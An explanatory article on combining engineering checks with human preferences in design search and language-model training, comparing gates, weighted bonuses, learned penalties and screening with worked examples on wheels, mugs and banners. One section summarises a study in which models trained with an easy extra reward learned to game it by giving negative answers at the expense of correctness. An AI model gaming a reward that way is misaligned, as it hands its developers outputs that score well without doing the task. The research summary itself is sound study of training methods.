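Suppose one pair has an expected appeal of 9, but each design has only a 50% chance of passing. If the two chances are independent, the pair's score is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. A second pair has an expected appeal of 6, and each design has a 90% chance of passing. Its score is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so the system shows the second pair.

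In simulations, this worked much better than a cruder rule that ignored the requirement when choosing pairs but automatically counted a passing design as the winner over a failing one. The cruder rule improved only slowly. It kept proposing designs that failed, and it didn't distinguish designs that lost because the person disliked them from designs that lost because they failed.

The method usually worked best when the software checked some random designs before the person began. On two mathematical test problems, 50 of these initial checks were about as useful as 200. On a more realistic problem, recoloring a banner advertisement, the method without any initial checks did no better than the alternatives. With 1,000 initial checks, about 90% of the banners it proposed met the requirement.

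For the banners, the requirement was a minimum click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on an advertisement. This property is hidden even from professionals. Iwai and colleagues asked 12 advertising designers to rank three versions of each of three banners, first by preference and then by how many clicks they expected. The designers' preferences ran against the actual clicks in 23 of the 36 rankings, compared with an average of 18 for random rankings. Because all the designers ranked the same few banners, this suggests that preference was no guide to clicks, but not that it was reliably wrong. The designers predicted the exact order of clicks in 3 of the 36 cases, compared with about 6 expected from guessing.

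In the main study, 11 professional designers recolored two banners, making 50 choices for each. For one banner, the system handled the click-through rate and the designers judged only looks, while for the other they had to consider both. On each of four questions about the system, seven or nine of the 11 gave a favorable answer. One designer complained that the ordinary version kept offering "ridiculously bad ones", which made the choice trivial, whereas the constrained version often offered two good banners. Choices between two good designs reveal more about taste, which is another reason to handle requirements first.

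However, nobody measured whether the finished banners attracted more clicks. The requirement applied to a click rate predicted by another model, which the researchers had told the designers was validated. Each prediction takes only 0.3 milliseconds, so the developers could have screened thousands of banners in advance, as in the wheel study. Learning the requirement during the search is more useful when each check takes minutes or hours.

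### Four ways to combine a check with a preference

Suppose raters give each design an appeal score a from 0 to 10, and let p be 1 if the design passes its check and 0 if it fails. Design A scores 9 but fails, while design B scores 6 and passes.

| Method | Formula | Which design wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Choose the highest a among designs with p = 1 | B |
| Weighted sum | Choose the highest a + b × p, where b is a bonus for passing | A if b is 2 (9 against 8); B if b is more than 3 |
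| Constraint with a learned penalty | Choose the highest a − λ × (1 − p), and raise λ while too many designs fail | A while λ is below 3, then B |
| Screening before the vote | Show raters only designs with p = 1, then choose the highest a | B, and no rater sees A |

A bonus of 4 would be enough for this pair but not for every pair. In the worst case, a failing design has an appeal of 10 and a passing one has an appeal of 0, so only a bonus above 10 guarantees that a passing design wins. Even then, if every design fails, the weighted sum still selects the most appealing one, while a gate rejects them all.

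The guarantee also depends on appeal having a maximum. Reward model scores usually don't have one, so a generator could find a failing design attractive enough to outweigh any fixed bonus. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this point in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. To keep the average violation of a requirement below ε, a fixed penalty should be at least the maximum reward divided by ε. If walls must be 2 millimeters thick and appeal runs from 0 to 10, a penalty of 100 points per missing millimeter rules out a shortfall of more than 0.1 millimeters. A smaller shortfall could still raise the total score if it made the design much more attractive.

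### Why a large bonus can fail in training

A bonus large enough to pick the right design from a list may still train a generator badly. In GRPO, a common training method, the generator makes a group of outputs for the same request. Software scores each output, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Suppose all eight designs fail, four with an appeal of 9 and four with an appeal of 6. The average is 7.5 and the spread is 1.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. Training then pushes the generator firmly toward the more attractive failures, whatever the size of the bonus, because no design earned it. With a gate, as in Mesh-Pro, all eight score zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

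Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, showed how much this can matter. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems and added a deliberately pointless reward for giving a negative number as the answer. Like good looks in a mug, this reward was easy to earn and had little to do with correctness, since only about 5% of right answers were negative. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

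| Training reward | Smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) | Larger model (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correct answers only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% negative answers | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Learned penalty | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Gate | 49.4% | 63.2% |

With equal weights, both models gave negative answers almost every time. A weight of 10% was safe for the larger model but disastrous for the smaller one, so a developer couldn't have relied on a weight that had worked before. For the smaller model, reducing the weight only delayed the collapse.

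In this gate, an output that fails the check scores zero, and one that passes earns something even without the extra quality. Adapted to the designs, with appeal and correctness counting equally, the score would be

p × (1 + a/10)/2.

Design A scores 0 and design B scores 0.8. A passing design with no appeal scores 0.5, so it still ranks above every failing design. Multiplying p by a would give that design 0, the same as a failing one.

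Li and colleagues also tested brevity, which was desirable but not required. With the gate, the larger model's answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, but it solved 58.1% of the problems instead of 63.4%. With equal weights, it solved only 22.0%. It solved 21.9% when training rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. That rule made brevity a requirement, so a long correct answer earned no more than a wrong one.

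In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar gate for models that answer questions about pictures. An answer that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

### Constraints with a learned penalty

A developer may not know in advance how large a penalty should be. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the training process to determine its size. They wanted a chatbot to be as helpful as possible without giving harmful answers, and raters judged helpfulness and harm separately. One model, trained on the helpfulness judgments, supplies a reward, and another, trained on the harm judgments, supplies a cost.

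Comparisons alone would not set a zero point for the cost, as with any Bradley–Terry score, so raters also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, considering 14 kinds of harm. Training pushes the cost of safe answers below zero and the cost of unsafe ones above it, which makes zero the threshold for passing.

The generator is then trained to maximize

average reward − λ × (average cost + d),

where d sets how strict the limit is. The penalty λ rises while the expression in brackets is above zero and falls when it is below.

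Suppose a generator can make only copies of designs A and B, and the developer allows 5% of its output to fail. If λ is below 3, A is worth more than B, so the generator makes more of A and the failure rate goes over the limit. That raises λ. Once λ passes 3, B is worth more, failures drop below 5%, and λ falls again. The balance is at λ = 3, where 5% of the output is A and 95% is B. The developer doesn't have to choose the value 3, but the full 5% of the output still fails because A is more attractive.

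After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the answers much more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the learned penalty.

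This success is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Li and colleagues found with a learned penalty, but the tasks were very different. Safe RLHF had a graded measure of harm for every answer, while the mathematics check returned only right or wrong, and the second reward was unrelated to quality.

For physical objects, the main drawback is that the constraint applies to the average across answers. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to meet it, but dropped that requirement because it is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. A rate of 2.45% is a great improvement for a chatbot, but if a company's mugs leaked at that rate, about one in 41 would be defective. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model answers.

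*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the trained model as a whole. The method uses held-out data to calculate an upper limit on the model's average harm score that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If the limit is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Because the check tests an average, a model that passes can still produce individual outputs that fail.

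Pandit and colleagues also object to learning the cost from comparisons. When raters compare two safe answers, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises that answer's cost even though it is safe. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause a safe answer to be classified as unsafe. Similarly, ranking mugs by wall thickness could make a 3-millimeter wall look like a failure next to a 4-millimeter one. Measuring each wall against the 2-millimeter minimum avoids the problem.

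Later work has improved the theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two versions of the method converge to the best solution without fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and requires every version of the model used during training to satisfy the constraints. That requirement matters little for wheels in a simulator, where failures do no harm, but it would matter for a robot that learned by handling real objects.

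### How screening differs from a gate

Running engineering checks before people vote selects the same design from the same list as running them afterwards, but it wastes less of the raters' time. If the wheel researchers had shown people four designs chosen at random from all 2,450,000, there would have been about a 5% chance that any of the four passed the checks. In about 19 rounds out of 20, checks after the vote would have rejected whichever wheel the person picked.

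If raters see only designs that passed screening, the reward model gets no data on failing designs and may score them highly. A developer who trains a generator with that reward model therefore needs to keep running the engineering checks, since the generator can still produce failures. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) combines checks with preference ranking for language models. A checker first tests the answers, then a judge ranks only those that passed, and wrong answers score zero.

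### Objections to checking first

The rules may be incomplete, as the sealed mug and the added flat base showed. Screening may make the failures they miss more dangerous, because people tend to trust a design that has passed an engineering check. But without screening, the designs would have those failures as well as the ones the rules catch. The practical answer is to tell raters exactly what the software has checked, let them reject anything they are shown, and add a rule when they find a new kind of failure.

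Rules can also be too strict and remove good designs before anyone sees them. A wheel with a spoke that ended on its neighbor instead of the rim would break the first geometric rule, but it might still be strong enough. Owaki and colleagues warn that a narrow idea of validity can exclude unconventional but valuable designs, and they recommend letting experts inspect what the software has removed. Compressing the design space adds to the problem, because a network trained on the remaining designs may reproduce the unusual ones poorly.

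Automatic checks of mathematics answers show how large this loss can be. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on problems whose answers can take many forms. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 10% to 68% of the correct ones. A reward model accepted up to 92% of the correct answers, but at that setting it also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

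Tao and colleagues therefore use the reward model to rank the passing and failing answers separately. Every passing answer still scores higher than every failing one, but a failing answer that looks right scores higher than one that doesn't. On problems that are hard to check, this raised a small model's score to 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained on the checker alone and 54.6 on the reward model alone. The method suits a checker that often rejects good work, but with a reliable test for leaks, it would mostly teach the generator to make leaking mugs look more attractive.

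Someone also has to set each threshold, and the choice can be arbitrary. In one of the banner simulations, the minimum click-through rate was the average of 1,000 random versions. The other methods have the same problem, since a weighted sum needs a bonus and a learned penalty needs a limit. But a threshold at least has a meaning outside the software. An engineer can argue about whether a wall should be 2 millimeters thick, while it is hard to say what a bonus of 4 points means.

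A hard threshold works less well when the quality has no natural pass mark. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training language models to give shorter answers without making them worse. When quality was a continuous score, the researchers tried rewarding brevity only above certain quality thresholds, but the models became unstable and wrote answers that were too short. Multiplying the two rewards worked better because the reward for brevity then grew gradually with quality. In a design, multiplying rewards would suit comfort or stiffness above the required minimum, while a hard threshold would still enforce the minimum.

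Computing time is a more practical difficulty. If each finite-element calculation took a minute, running all six for each of the 2,450,000 wheels would take one computer 28 years. The geometric rules take almost no time, so a developer can run them first and simulate only the wheels that pass. Owaki and colleagues suggest checking a sample when there are too many designs to check, or training a fast model to predict the results.

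The alternative is to check only the wheels that a person is about to see. Twenty rounds of four wheels would need 80 sets of calculations, but at a minute per calculation, the person would wait 24 minutes between rounds. Screening in advance avoids the wait and lets many people search the same space.

Some checks are too slow for either approach. Ahmadianshalchi, Belakaria and Doppa (2023), in *Preference-Aware Constrained Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, consider analog circuits, where few designs meet all the constraints and only a slow simulation can identify them. Their method first looks for any design that passes. Once it has found one, it uses the engineer's preferences, such as efficiency over speed, to choose among designs that it predicts will pass. It simulates every design it selects, because the prediction may be wrong.

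A wheel maker could likewise use quick checks to decide which designs to show people, and run the slowest tests, such as loading a real wheel until it breaks, only on the few designs people choose. If the favorite fails, the maker can use the choices already recorded to pick the next wheel to test.
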